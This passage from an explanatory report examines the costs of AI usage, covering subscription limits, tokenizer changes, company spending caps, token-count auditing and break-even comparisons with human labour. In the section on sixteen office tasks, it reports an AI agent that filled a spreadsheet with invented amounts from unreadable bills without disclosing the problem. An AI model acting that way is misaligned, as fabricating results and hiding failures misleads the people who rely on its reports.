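- **The end of Google's launch offer.** Gemini 4 Carbon's effective price doubled overnight, but some customers probably brought work forward, which would exaggerate the drop in use afterwards.

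The sellers have the usage records for all three. For now, the broadband research is the best evidence that people respond to caps before they reach them, but it can't show how strongly AI users respond.

### When the employer pays

An employee whose company pays for AI pays nothing to use it, whether the company's plan is metered or a subscription. If managers also reward heavy use, the employee's effective price is negative. The consultant's $1 email is then worth sending to an agent even for $2, because the company pays and she gets the credit for using AI.

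Meta told staff that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and an internal leaderboard ranked employees by the tokens they used. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that staff on the leaderboard had used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that some had left agents running for hours to raise their totals, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. The top user used 281 billion tokens, which would cost about $1.4 million at Claude Opus 4.6's input price of $5 per million tokens. The cost would be closer to $140,000 if nearly all of those tokens were re-read text, billed at a tenth of that price, and Meta may have paid less than list price. Meta said that the employee who ran the leaderboard took it down voluntarily.

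Amazon had a similar problem. The company closed an internal leaderboard after staff ran unnecessary work to improve their scores, according to a Financial Times report that Bu summarises. It instead began measuring whether engineers regularly used AI to produce useful code.

Uber encouraged its engineers to use tools such as Claude Code as much as possible and ranked teams by usage. Its 2026 budget for AI coding tools ran out in four months, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*. Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told The Information that he had gone "back to the drawing board" on spending. Neither Angelo nor Rogelberg gives the size of the budget, so the amount overspent is unclear. Willison noted in June that Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would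 become, so some of the overrun reflects a poor forecast rather than waste.

ServiceNow, which sells business software, also says it used up its full-year budget for Anthropic's tools early. In The Information's *Why Anthropic Costs Are Unpredictable*, its chief digital information officer, Kellie Romack, said one reason was that Anthropic did not automatically show customers which employees were using which tools, how much, or for what. Without that information, a company can see its total bill rising but can't tell whether the money is going to a valuable project or to an employee trying to climb a leaderboard.

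### Budgets for staff

Uber responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 a month on each AI coding tool, so someone who used two tools could spend $3,000 a month. A spokesperson confirmed the limit in June, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

That limit is generous by the standards of other companies. Anthropic's August figures for Claude Code work out to an average of about $273 per developer over 21 working days, with 90 percent of users below $630. If Uber's engineers were similar, the cap would affect only a few very heavy users. These may be the people Uber wanted to reach, but they could also include some of its most productive engineers.

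A personal cap also gives employees the same incentives as a subscription. An engineer who has spent $200 of a $1,500 cap has no financial reason to choose a cheaper model, while one who has spent $1,490 may have to put off an important repair. If engineers can't transfer their allowances, the company can't use what light users leave unspent to cover heavy users. GitHub's pooled credits avoid that problem, but someone then has to stop a few people from using up the pool.

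In a June memo to about 6,000 staff, Meta announced limits on employees' token use and a platform to track spending in real time, as Mann (2026) first reported in *Tokenminimizing*. According to The Decoder's *Meta shifts from "tokenmaxxing" to token managing*, which summarises Mann's report, Meta warned in the memo that internal use alone was on course to cost billions of dollars in 2026, and that employees and teams had been unable to see or control their own use. It plans to introduce token budgets and allocations in 2027. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had already told staff that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

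Budgets of this kind work best when the people who hold them know what their tasks are worth. A team that can spend its allowance on anything tends to drop its least valuable work first. Separate limits for each person or tool can't reflect those differences in value.

By August, Uber was describing its costs as an engineering problem. Rogelberg reports that the company had quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced AI tools while its cost per token fell. It had improved its caching, changed the default model, tested new models for efficiency and shown engineers what their usage cost per hour. Naga did not say whether Uber's total computing use had gone up or down. If four times as many people each used as many tokens as before, the cost per token would have to fall by 75 percent to keep the bill level.

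Cost per token is also a poor measure of efficiency, because long agent sessions consist mostly of cheap re-read text. Input costs $5 per million tokens for the five-message chat described earlier, while it averages about $0.74 per million for the 40-turn coding job with caching. If a company's staff moved from chats to agents, its cost per token would fall by 85 percent, but each piece of work would cost 35 times as much.

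### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Many companies are trying to cut costs by routing, which means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that the saving depends on two things: the gap in price between the models, and the share of the work that really needs the expensive one. If the expensive model costs R times as much as the cheap one and handles a share h of the tokens, then:

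saving = (1 − h) × (1 − 1/R)

The paper uses invented prices and advises readers to substitute real ones before buying. At list price, Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as Claude Haiku 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At that ratio, moving half the tokens from Fable to Haiku saves 49 percent. The tenfold reduction in the paper's title would require sending less than 9 percent of the tokens to Fable.

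That is harder than it sounds, because difficult tasks are usually long. Suppose only one task in ten needs Fable, but each of those uses five times as many tokens as an easy task. Fable then handles 36 percent of the tokens, and the saving falls from 89 to 63 percent. The formula also assumes that both models use the same number of tokens on a given task, but price reversals show that they often don't. It leaves out the cost when the router sends a hard task to the cheap model and someone has to notice and rerun it.

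Companies that own AI tools can also move their staff onto them. Meta wants its staff to use its own coding assistant, MetaCode, instead of outside tools such as Claude, although The Decoder notes that Meta's models don't yet match the best available. Angelo cites a report by The Verge that Microsoft began cancelling most of its direct Claude Code licences in May and moving engineers to GitHub Copilot's command-line tool. These companies save money partly by not paying another seller's margin. But if an engineer needs three attempts with the in-house tool for a task that Claude would have done in one, the extra working time can easily cancel out that saving.

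## Why are plans and model tiers hard to compare?

A company that wants to move work to a cheaper plan or model needs to know how much work each one covers, but sellers describe this in different units. GitHub includes a dollar amount of credit, OpenAI counts messages in one part of ChatGPT and tokens in another, and Anthropic sells Claude's larger plans as multiples of the smallest one, whose size it doesn't publish.

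### Turning plans into tasks per month

Claude Max costs $100 a month and includes five times the usage of the $20 Pro plan, both per five hours and per week, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* For Pro, Anthropic states only that there is a five-hour limit and a weekly limit, and that the number of messages depends on their length, the attached files and the model. Buyers therefore can't work out from the published terms how many tasks either plan covers.

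The multiples do allow comparisons between Claude plans if they refer to the same period. The $200 plan, now called Ultra, was formerly called "Max 20x". The Chinese-language article *Claude宣布取消5小时限制！首批Ultra用户已“解封”* (梦瑶, 2026) explains that the 20 applied to the five-hour window, while the weekly allowance is 10 times Pro's. All three plans therefore give the same weekly usage per dollar. SemiAnalysis's June estimates implied that the $200 plan gave 20 times as much usage as Pro. Anthropic may have changed the terms since then, or SemiAnalysis may have used the five-hour multiple for the smaller plans.

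Max subscribers can use half of their weekly limit on Fable, but Anthropic doesn't say how much faster Fable uses up that limit than other Claude models do. If it uses twice as much per task, half the limit covers a quarter as many tasks as the full limit would on another model. If it uses five times as much, half the limit covers a tenth as many. Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, has its own meter and weekly limits. Anthropic's *Claude Design subscription usage and pricing* describes the Pro allowance as "Quick explorations, one-off use".

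OpenAI publishes more detail about its limits. Its *ChatGPT Business models and limits*, from late October, lists 15 to 150 messages with GPT-6.1 Sol per five-hour window for a Standard seat, if the user runs the work on their own computer. Someone who fills one window on each of 21 working days could send 315 to 3,150 messages a month. The range is wide because long jobs use more of the allowance than short ones, and OpenAI warns that a message count is "not a reliable measure of remaining usage". OpenAI also applies weekly limits, but Morph, a software vendor that tracks Codex pricing, found no published numbers for them.

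Credits are the easiest usage unit to convert to dollars. Morph puts the price of an OpenAI credit at 4 cents. OpenAI charges 50 credits per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Sol, which comes to $2, the same as the API price. OpenAI estimates that a typical Codex task with that model takes 2 to 15 credits, which is 8 to 60 cents at Morph's price.

| What the buyer gets | Price | Published size | Tasks per month |
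|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | Two limits, no figures | Unknown |
| Claude Max | $100 | 5 × Pro | 5 × unknown |
| ChatGPT Business, Standard seat | $20 (annual billing) | 15–150 messages per five hours | 315–3,150 if each message is a task, less whatever the weekly limit removes |
| OpenAI credits | $20 | 2–15 credits per task | 33–250 |

Even a credit buys different amounts of usage in different parts of ChatGPT. A GPT-6 message in an ordinary chat costs 10 credits at any reasoning effort from medium to extra high. Codex charges for the same model by the token, so a request with 20,000 input and 5,000 output tokens costs 2.25 credits. With the same input, the chat message is cheaper only if the model generates more than 36,000 output tokens, including reasoning. Credits and included allowances also don't convert at a fixed rate. In early November, OpenAI's Fast mode used credits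 at twice the standard rate but used the included allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate.

### Terms that move

Plan comparisons can also go out of date within weeks. OpenAI doubled the allowances on its Pro and Business Premium plans the day before Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for Ultra, according to 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026). Anthropic also extended its summer bonus on Claude Code's weekly limits again, to 31 August.

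Published limits and prices sometimes include temporary offers. VentureBeat reported that when OpenAI introduced a $100 Pro tier in April with five times the Codex limits of Plus, the limits on its pricing page included a doubling that would end on 31 May. A buyer comparing the displayed numbers would have seen ten times the Plus allowance. At about the same time, OpenAI lowered its displayed ranges and began counting code reviews per five hours instead of per week, so the old and new tables could not be compared line by line. Anthropic gave eligible Pro subscribers a one-time credit, advertised as $100, when Fable 5 left their plan in July. Anyone who tried Fable on Pro that month would have found it cheaper than it later became.

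Default reasoning effort differs between models, and a seller can also change the default model. On Enterprise plans, Anthropic switches any default set to a Fable model to Fable 5.2 seven days after Fable 5.2's release, unless an administrator opts out. ChatGPT can automatically add reasoning to a quick "Instant" chat, which may use up the subscriber's reasoning allowance.

### Different models count the same text differently

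API prices per million tokens aren't directly comparable between models because the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, differs between them. The same page can be 1,000 tokens for one model and 1,400 for another.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in spring 2026, it kept the price of Opus 4.6 ($5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens) but changed the tokenizer, and said that the same text could take 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison ran Opus 4.7's system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, through both tokenizers and got 1.46 times as many tokens with the new one. For that text, $5 per million new tokens is equivalent to $7.30 per million old ones. The increase is above Anthropic's range, though one document can't establish the average.

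OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, which covers far more text, compares Anthropic's token counts with those of OpenRouter's own tokenizer for requests to the old and new models. The new tokenizer produced 32 to 45 percent more tokens than the old one, with the largest increases on short prompts. The requests to the two models were not identical, so some of the difference could come from what people sent. Jellyfish Research's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax*, which uses data from about 17,000 Claude Code users, summarizes the general view as a price rise of up to 40 percent while the list price stayed the same.

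OpenRouter also found that caching absorbed most of the increase, which is true in dollars. If every token count rose by 40 percent, the input for the 40-turn job described earlier would cost $4.72 more at these prices without caching and only 70 cents more with it. The bill would rise by 40 percent either way, and by less only if something else also changed, such as shorter answers or a larger share of cached text.

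A new tokenizer can shrink a subscription allowance without any announced change to the limits. If the cap is measured in tokens and stays the same, but the same text now takes 1.35 times as many tokens, an allowance that covered 100 pages covers about 74. The seller could raise the cap to compensate, but if the cap is undisclosed, subscribers can't tell whether that happened.

### One answer, two token counts

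The token count for the same text can vary even with a single model. Tokenizers have a standard way of splitting each piece of text, but a model can spell out a word in smaller pieces when it generates an answer. Researchers call this tokenization multiplicity. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small open model, translating a sentence into German, produced identical translations in 26 tokens and in 28, which makes the longer version 7.7 percent more expensive.

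They tested this with short Wikipedia texts in three tasks: translation, spell checking and rephrasing. For each task and language, they wrote 100 prompts and sent each one 100 times, changing only the random seed. Then they looked for pairs of identical answers with different token counts. In German, every model except Google's Gemini produced such pairs in at least one task, and the version with the most tokens cost up to 15 percent more than the one with the fewest. The problem was more common in less widely used languages. With one OpenAI model, at least 7 percent of the Turkish and Swahili prompts produced identical answers at different prices.

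In long answers these differences don't reliably cancel out, because when a model first wrote a word with an unusual sequence of tokens, it used the same sequence for every later occurrence in 88 percent of cases. The researchers also tested a fix that blocks these sequences during generation. Models using it scored slightly lower on most tasks, by amounts within the margin of error, and took about the same time. Most buyers can ignore the effect, since reruns of the same agent task vary in cost by far more than 15 percent.

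Token bills are hard to check because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic return the answer and a token count but, for many models, not the tokens themselves. A buyer who recounts the text and gets a different number can't tell an error from an honest but unusual way of splitting the text into tokens. For hidden reasoning tokens, the buyer has no text to recount.

### Auditing the count

A dishonest provider could overcharge by reporting more tokens than its model produced. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, describe a model that writes "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. The provider could report seven and charge 75 percent more for the same words.

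Their remedy is an outside auditor with access to the model's next-token probabilities, the likelihoods from which it picks each token. The auditor sends a series of prompts. For each reply, the auditor uses the probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would need on average to write exactly that text, and subtracts the estimate from the reported count. Call the difference E. The auditor then updates a running score, which starts at 1:

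new score = old score × (1 + λ × E)

Here λ is a small constant that sets how much weight each reply gets. An honest provider's E averages zero, so the score doesn't tend to rise. A provider that pads its counts pushes the score up by a similar proportion with each reply, and the auditor raises the alarm when it reaches 20. If λ is small enough that the score can't go negative, an honest provider has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however long the audit runs. With λ at 0.07, the value for one of the models, a provider that added exactly one token to every reply would reach 20 after 45 replies, and one that added three would reach it after 16. The actual number of replies is less predictable because E varies randomly.

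Artola Velasco and colleagues ran 150 audits of honest providers for each of three models and saw no false alarms, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2 percent per model. They also simulated providers that split one, two or three tokens per reply into smaller pieces. The audit caught all of them within about 70 replies.

The test is sensitive, since one extra token in a 500-token answer is an overcharge of 0.2 percent. But the providers were all simulated with small open models, and the audit needs access that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give to customers. The EU's AI Act lets market regulators demand the source code of high-risk systems in some cases, which the researchers see as a precedent. An auditor would also need to see the hidden reasoning to check that part of the bill.

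Neither study found a company that overcounts. Chatzi and colleagues' price differences arise when providers count honestly, and the researchers who ran the audit programmed the cheats themselves. In the known counting error at a large seller, OpenAI undercounted some Codex usage and then corrected it.

### Are vague limits justified?

Sellers have a reason not to promise a fixed number of tokens, because their computing capacity changes. Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on paid plans and ended a peak-hour reduction in limits after it agreed to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*). If it had promised a fixed number, it would have had to break that promise in a shortage or set the number low enough to meet in the worst month.

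That is a good reason to change limits but a weaker reason to hide them. Anthropic could publish the current size of the Pro allowance with a date, as DeepSeek does with its peak and off-peak prices. It already announces changes as exact percentages, so it presumably knows how large the limits are. OpenAI publishes message ranges, though wide ones, and has still been able to revise them.

Plans are easy to compare when they include credits at list price, as GitHub's Copilot plans do. Cursor, which sells a coding editor, also stated its allowances in dollars in a forum reply, *Question about Sonnet 4 costs and the Ultra plan*: $20 of usage for $20, or $400 for $200, plus a bonus of unstated size. With credits, though, buyers take on the uncertainty that a flat fee removes. OpenAI, for example, gives a range of 2 to 15 credits for a typical task. Because of price reversals, a dollar of usage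 also buys different amounts of finished work on different models.

### Testing plans on your own work

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by running the same sample of their own recent tasks on each plan or model. The sample should include easy and hard tasks in their usual proportions, and the buyer should decide what counts as acceptable before seeing any results. For each task, they record the cost, whether they accepted the result, and how long they spent instructing, waiting and checking.

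With pay-per-token access, the cost is on the bill. With a subscription, the buyer can read the usage display before and after the sample, provided nobody uses the account for anything else in between. Suppose 20 tasks give these results:

| | $100 subscription | Pay per token |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the sample | 16% of the weekly limit | $28 |
| Accepted results | 15 | 16 |
| Person's time | 160 minutes | 140 minutes |

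If 20 tasks use 16 percent of the weekly limit, the plan allows 125 tasks a week, of which about 94 would be acceptable. That is about 406 acceptable results a month, or 25 cents each if the buyer uses the whole allowance. Paying by the token costs $28 ÷ 16 = $1.75 per accepted result. The subscription is therefore cheaper for anyone who needs more than 57 accepted results a month, not counting the extra time. This comparison doesn't require knowing how many tokens the plan contains or how the seller counts them.

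A sample of 20 tasks is too small to show fine differences between plans. Fifteen successes out of 20 are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 53 to 89 percent, so the difference between 15 and 16 successes is not meaningful. Cost measurements are noisy too, and if the usage display rounds to whole percentages, a few small tasks may not change it. Twenty tasks are enough to identify a plan that costs three times as much per result, but choosing between two close options takes many more and may not be worth the effort.

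The buyer should not test during a launch offer, and should write down the date, model version and effort setting. A buyer who keeps the sample can run the same tasks again when the seller changes the model or the limits.

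## How should the cost of AI work be compared with the cost of human work?

A buyer who has tested a model on their own tasks knows roughly what it costs and how often the result is good enough. To decide whether to use it, they also need to know what a person would charge for the same work and what happens when the model fails.

### Cost per success

Let a be the token cost of one attempt and p the chance that the attempt gives an acceptable result. If the buyer retries after every failure, then on average:

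cost per success = a ÷ p

The expected cost of a correct answer is the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs $10 on average. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to compare models with each other and with human experts. It estimates an expert's cost as hourly pay multiplied by time, and assumes that a qualified expert is almost always right.

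The model with the lowest cost per correct answer depends on the task. In tests of ten models released up to February 2025, the small model Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers for about 0.005 cents per correct answer, compared with 1.9 cents for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. On AIME competition maths problems, a buyer choosing between Llama and a human expert would pay $15.33 per correct answer, while one choosing between OpenAI's o3-mini and the expert would pay $2.03. Asking a model the same question three or four times and taking the most common answer never lowered the cost per correct answer.

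The AIME figures are optimistic because they are based on the buyer always picking the cheaper option for each problem. In practice the buyer often has to pay for failed attempts before learning that a model can't solve a problem. The figures also leave out the cost of checking.

### Checking and redoing the work

Two human costs are missing from a ÷ p. Let r be the cost of the time someone spends instructing the AI and checking its result, and H the cost of having a person do the whole task. If a person takes over whenever the AI fails:

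expected cost = a + r + (1 − p) × H

Without AI the task costs H, so trying the AI first saves money when a + r is less than p × H.

Suppose a person would charge $100 for a task. An AI attempt costs $5 in tokens and $25 in review, and succeeds half the time. The expected cost is 5 + 25 + 50 = $80, a saving of $20. Changing one number at a time gives:

| Change | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| None | $80.00 |
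| Token cost doubles to $10 | $85.00 |
| Tokens are free | $75.00 |
| Review takes half as long | $67.50 |
| Success rate rises to 70% | $60.00 |
| Success rate falls to 30% | $100.00 |

Doubling the token price adds only $5, while raising the success rate by ten percentage points saves $10. The token price matters much more when the task is small. If the person would charge $12 and the review costs $1, the AI's expected cost is also $12 ($1 for review, $5 for tokens and $6 for having the person redo failed work), so using it saves nothing.

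The formula treats a failed draft as worthless, which often understates its value. If the person can repair the draft for $60 instead of starting again, the expected cost falls from $80 to $60. A bad draft can also mislead the person who takes it over, and the repair may then cost more than $100.

### Trying again

The buyer can let the AI retry a failed task once before handing it to a person. If the second attempt also has a 50 percent chance of success, the expected cost is 30 + 0.5 × (30 + 50) = $70. As the number of independent attempts allowed grows, the expected cost approaches (a + r) ÷ p, or $60.

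Second attempts usually succeed less often than that, because a failure is a sign that the task is hard for the model. In this example, a second attempt saves money only if it succeeds more than 30 percent of the time. At 20 percent, it raises the expected cost from $80 to $85.

An average success rate doesn't show whether a second attempt will save money. One model might have an even chance on every task, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50 percent, but a second attempt lowers the cost to $70 for the first model and raises it to $95 for the second. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call the reasoning behind cost-of-pass flawed on these grounds. The criticism is a little unfair to Erol and colleagues, who define the success rate separately for each problem, but it does apply to anyone who divides a model's cost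 by its average pass rate on a benchmark. A buyer with a test sample can rerun the failures and count how many succeed the second time.

### Errors that pass review

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer catches every bad result. Suppose instead that 5 percent of accepted results contain an error that later costs $1,000 to fix. Half of all attempts are accepted, so this adds 0.5 × 0.05 × $1,000 = $25 to the average cost of a task. The expected cost rises from $80 to $105, which makes the AI more expensive than the person.

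More careful review might fix that. If another $10 of checking caught four in five of these errors, the person would redo 52 percent of tasks instead of 50, and hidden errors would cost $5 per task. The total would be $5 + $35 + $52 + $5 = $97.

People make hidden errors too, so the comparison has to include the cost of errors on both sides. If 1 percent of the tasks a person does contain a hidden $1,000 error, doing everything by hand costs $110 per task. The AI route also costs $110, because the person still does half the tasks. Above 1 percent, the AI is cheaper again. A buyer who assumes perfect human work, as Erol and colleagues nearly do, will underrate the AI.

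Agents can also do damage on attempts that the reviewer rejects. In *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, a survey of research on agent costs, Liu and Li (2026) point out that deleting data or writing the wrong data takes few tokens but can cause irreversible harm. If one attempt in a thousand destroys data worth $20,000, that adds an average of $20 to the cost of every attempt, including retries, which is the whole saving in the original example. Limiting what an agent can delete may therefore save more than switching to a cheaper model.

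### Choosing between a cheap model and a strong one

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding agents, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4 percent of them, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3 percent. Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon's cloud division said Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus and was about 3.5 times as fast. At those ratios, an Opus run would have cost about $14.10 and taken 50 minutes.

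Dividing cost by pass rate gives $2.16 per success for Ergo and $16.53 for Opus, which makes Ergo look nearly eight times cheaper. That assumes the buyer can keep rerunning Ergo until it succeeds. If a person has to take over after one failure, at a cost of F:

- Ergo costs $1.41 + 0.346 × F
- Opus costs $14.10 + 0.147 × F

Ergo and Opus cost the same when F, the cost of having an engineer finish the job, is about $64, or 4.5 times the cost of one Opus run. Ergo is cheaper if the engineer costs $30, at $11.79 against $18.51, and Opus is cheaper if the engineer costs $100, at $28.80 against $36.01. Review doesn't affect this comparison as long as each result gets one check of the same length.

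The break-even point depends on the kind of work. The table uses other scores that Amazon published and assumes that Ergo always costs a tenth as much as Opus, although Amazon's cloud division gave that ratio only for the software test.

| Test | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Ergo is cheaper if a failure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2% | 71.3% | Any amount |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.2% | 65.2% | 4.7 Opus runs |
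| Amazon's software tasks | 65.4% | 85.3% | 4.5 Opus runs |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5% | 60.1% | 2.3 Opus runs |

The price gap may also be smaller than tenfold. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien describes using each model once to turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, or three to five times as much. At those prices and Amazon's pass rates, Ergo would be cheaper only if a failure cost less than 3.3 to 4 times the price of an Opus run. One run per model can't establish the price ratio, but even a large change in the ratio moves the break-even point only a little.

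Bien's run also shows how hard it is to count a success, because a pass-or-fail score would miss the differences between the two models' work. Both finished the job, but Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo 20. Opus asked whether to leave out a personal topic about the guest, which Ergo included without asking. However, Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found that one start-up's team was joining another company.

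As with low and high reasoning effort, running Ergo first and sending its failures to Opus saves money only if checking is cheap. Suppose Opus can solve every task that Ergo solves. The combination then solves as many tasks as Opus alone and costs $6.29 in tokens instead of $14.10, but it needs 1.35 checks per task instead of one. It is cheaper if a check costs less than about $23, or 14 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

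### Putting a price on mistakes and delay

Zellinger and Thomson generalise this kind of comparison. They add up four costs for each request:

token cost + (price of delay × time taken) + price of an error, if the answer is wrong + price of abstaining, if the model declines to answer

Each price is the most that the buyer would pay to avoid one mistake, one second of waiting or one unanswered question. The best model is the one with the lowest average total cost. In the earlier example, a mistake is priced at $100 if the reviewer catches it and $1,000 if the reviewer misses it. If a model declines a task it would have got wrong, the buyer pays a person $100 to do it but avoids the risk of a $1,000 error.

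The cost of an error is often the hardest number to find. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice claims. They assume that a doctor faces one claim per 100,000 diagnoses, that a claim costs $500,000, that two-thirds of claims follow a real error, and that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. On these assumptions, one error in 1,500 leads to a claim, so the average error costs the doctor about $333. This figure covers the doctor's legal risk but not the harm to patients who never sue, so a hospital that used it to choose a model would be too tolerant of mistakes.

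They then compared three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest competition problems in the MATH dataset. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question and took up to ten times as long, but made far fewer mistakes. Ignoring delay, they were the better choice once a mistake cost more than 20 cents according to the detailed results, or 1 cent according to the summary. Even 20 cents is a low threshold. If someone has to spend five minutes redoing the question, the mistake costs more than that at any wage above $2.40 an hour.

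When waiting is more expensive, a mistake must also cost more before reasoning models become the better choice. When waiting cost up to $5 a minute, or $300 an hour, the reasoning models were generally better once a mistake cost more than $10. At $10 a minute, the threshold was $100 in the detailed results but $10 in the introduction.

Zellinger and Thomson also tested cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence in the answer is low. With no charge for delay, going straight to the large model was generally better once a mistake cost more than 10 cents. Sun and colleagues had better results from starting at low reasoning effort, but they could check answers with a test's grader, while a cascade relies on the small model's assessment of its own answer. One cascade did beat the large model at almost every price per mistake, because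 its small model, Llama 3.1 405B, was unusually good at recognising its own mistakes. The same model also graded the answers, which may have inflated its results.

They advise using the most powerful model available for meaningful human work, because mistakes cost far more than tokens. That was clearly right for their 2025 models, which cost 1 to 10 cents per question. It is less clearly right for agents, since an Opus run on Amazon's tasks costs about $14. On those tasks, the stronger model is worth its price only when a failure costs more than $64, or about 38 minutes of the $100-an-hour engineer's time. A failure costs more than that in many coding jobs, but probably not in a small edit to a web page.

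### What belongs in the human cost

The comparison depends on an accurate figure for H, and for most employers a person's wage is too low. If an employee's wage is $50 an hour, and benefits, payroll taxes and equipment add 40 percent, each hour costs $70. A task that takes an hour and a half then costs $105 instead of $75. With $30 of tokens and review, the AI needs a 40 percent success rate to break even against the wage, but only 29 percent against the full cost. Review time must also be priced at its full cost, often at a higher rate, because the reviewer tends to be more senior than the person who would have done the task.

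Employers also bear risks when people do the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, July 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a firm gives a task to an AI agent if the agent's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the person's. The person's cost includes pay, the cost of skill, and the risk of errors, absence and staff leaving. The agent's cost includes running costs, a share of the cost of developing the system, and the risk of unreliable results, broken rules and a damaged reputation. The firm weights these risks by how much they matter to it, so a regulated business can choose an expensive employee over a cheap agent while another firm chooses the agent for the same task.

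In the basic version of the model, the whole task goes to people or AI, whichever is cheaper, so a small price change can shift all of the work. They share a task only if their costs are equal or the firm imposes a rule, such as a minimum human share. Banerjee and colleagues offer no data, so a firm has to estimate every risk itself, and the answer can depend on those guesses.

Buyers also benefit from spreading development costs over many uses. Suppose a firm spends $2,000 on writing instructions, connecting an agent to its files and building automatic checks. If the agent saves $20 per task, the firm needs 100 tasks to recover the money. A claims department would do that many in a month, but a small office might take years, and it would probably have changed models by then.

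Waiting costs money only if it holds something up. If an engineer who costs $1 a minute sits idle while the agent works, the 36 extra minutes that Opus takes on Amazon's tasks add $36 to its cost, and Opus becomes worthwhile only when a failure costs about $243, up from $64. If the engineer does other work in the meantime, the threshold stays near $64, plus an allowance for the interruption. Similarly, a freelancer who can't start until next week may cost a client more in delay than in fees.

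An employee also learns from doing a task, and the employer loses some of that learning if an AI does it instead. If each task a trainee completes cuts the cost of later tasks by $40 in total, the firm in the $80 example loses an average of $20 of learning per task, because the trainee still does half the tasks. That cancels the saving. The firm is never billed for this loss, and it is hard to estimate. Review may also cost more later if fewer people have done enough of the work to spot errors in it. The loss is close to zero when the AI takes over a routine task that an experienced employee has already done hundreds of times.

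Finally, saved time is worth money only if someone uses it. In the $80 example, the AI saves $25 of people's time and costs $5 in tokens. If H is a contractor's fee, the firm keeps the whole $20. If H is part of a salary, the firm pays the salary anyway, and what it gains depends on the share of the saved time, u, that goes into other useful work:

gain = u × (p × H − r) − a

With these numbers, the AI pays for itself if employees put at least 20 percent of the saved time to good use. If the tokens cost $20 instead of $5, the minimum rises to 80 percent. A firm that turns clients away for lack of staff can gain more than the salary cost of each saved hour, so u can exceed 1. In a department with too little to do, u is close to zero, and every token adds to costs until the firm finds more work or cuts staff.

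## Is AI cheaper than people on the same task?

A buyer needs measured figures for token use, success rate, review time and the cost of human labor to work out the break-even point. Since 2025, several research groups have collected such figures by giving people and AI agents the same work. The token bill is usually a small fraction of the person's pay, but the finished work isn't necessarily cheaper, because some of the AI's output is unusable and someone has to identify it.

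### Sixteen office tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, October 2025) compared freelancers and AI agents on 16 computer tasks in data analysis, engineering, administration, writing and design, such as checking attendance records and building a company's landing page. For each task, the researchers hired three qualified people through the freelance marketplace Upwork and let them use any software they liked. Four agents did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, the commercial agent Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands running on GPT-4o and on Claude Sonnet 4.

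The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 96.2 and 90.4 percent less, respectively. On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time.

The agents' success rates, however, were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. Some of their failures were hard to see. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it put plausible made-up numbers in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble with the company reports it had received and searched the web for other versions.

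The cost figures cover only the running costs of the two OpenHands agents. They are averages per attempt, so an attempt that produces a spreadsheet of made-up numbers counts the same as a successful one. Wang and colleagues note that people may still need to check the work, but they don't estimate what that would cost. By the break-even formula, an agent that costs $2.39 and succeeds half the time saves money on a $24.79 task only if checking costs less than about $10. A reviewer can find invented amounts in the spreadsheet only by going back to the bills, and that is most of the original job.

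The freelancers used AI tools in about a quarter of their sessions. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 percent faster than those who didn't use it, while people who handed over the whole task were 17.7 percent slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. I wouldn't rely on the second figure, because it comes from only about three people, and Wang and colleagues suspect they were less skilled.

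### Professional work, with review included

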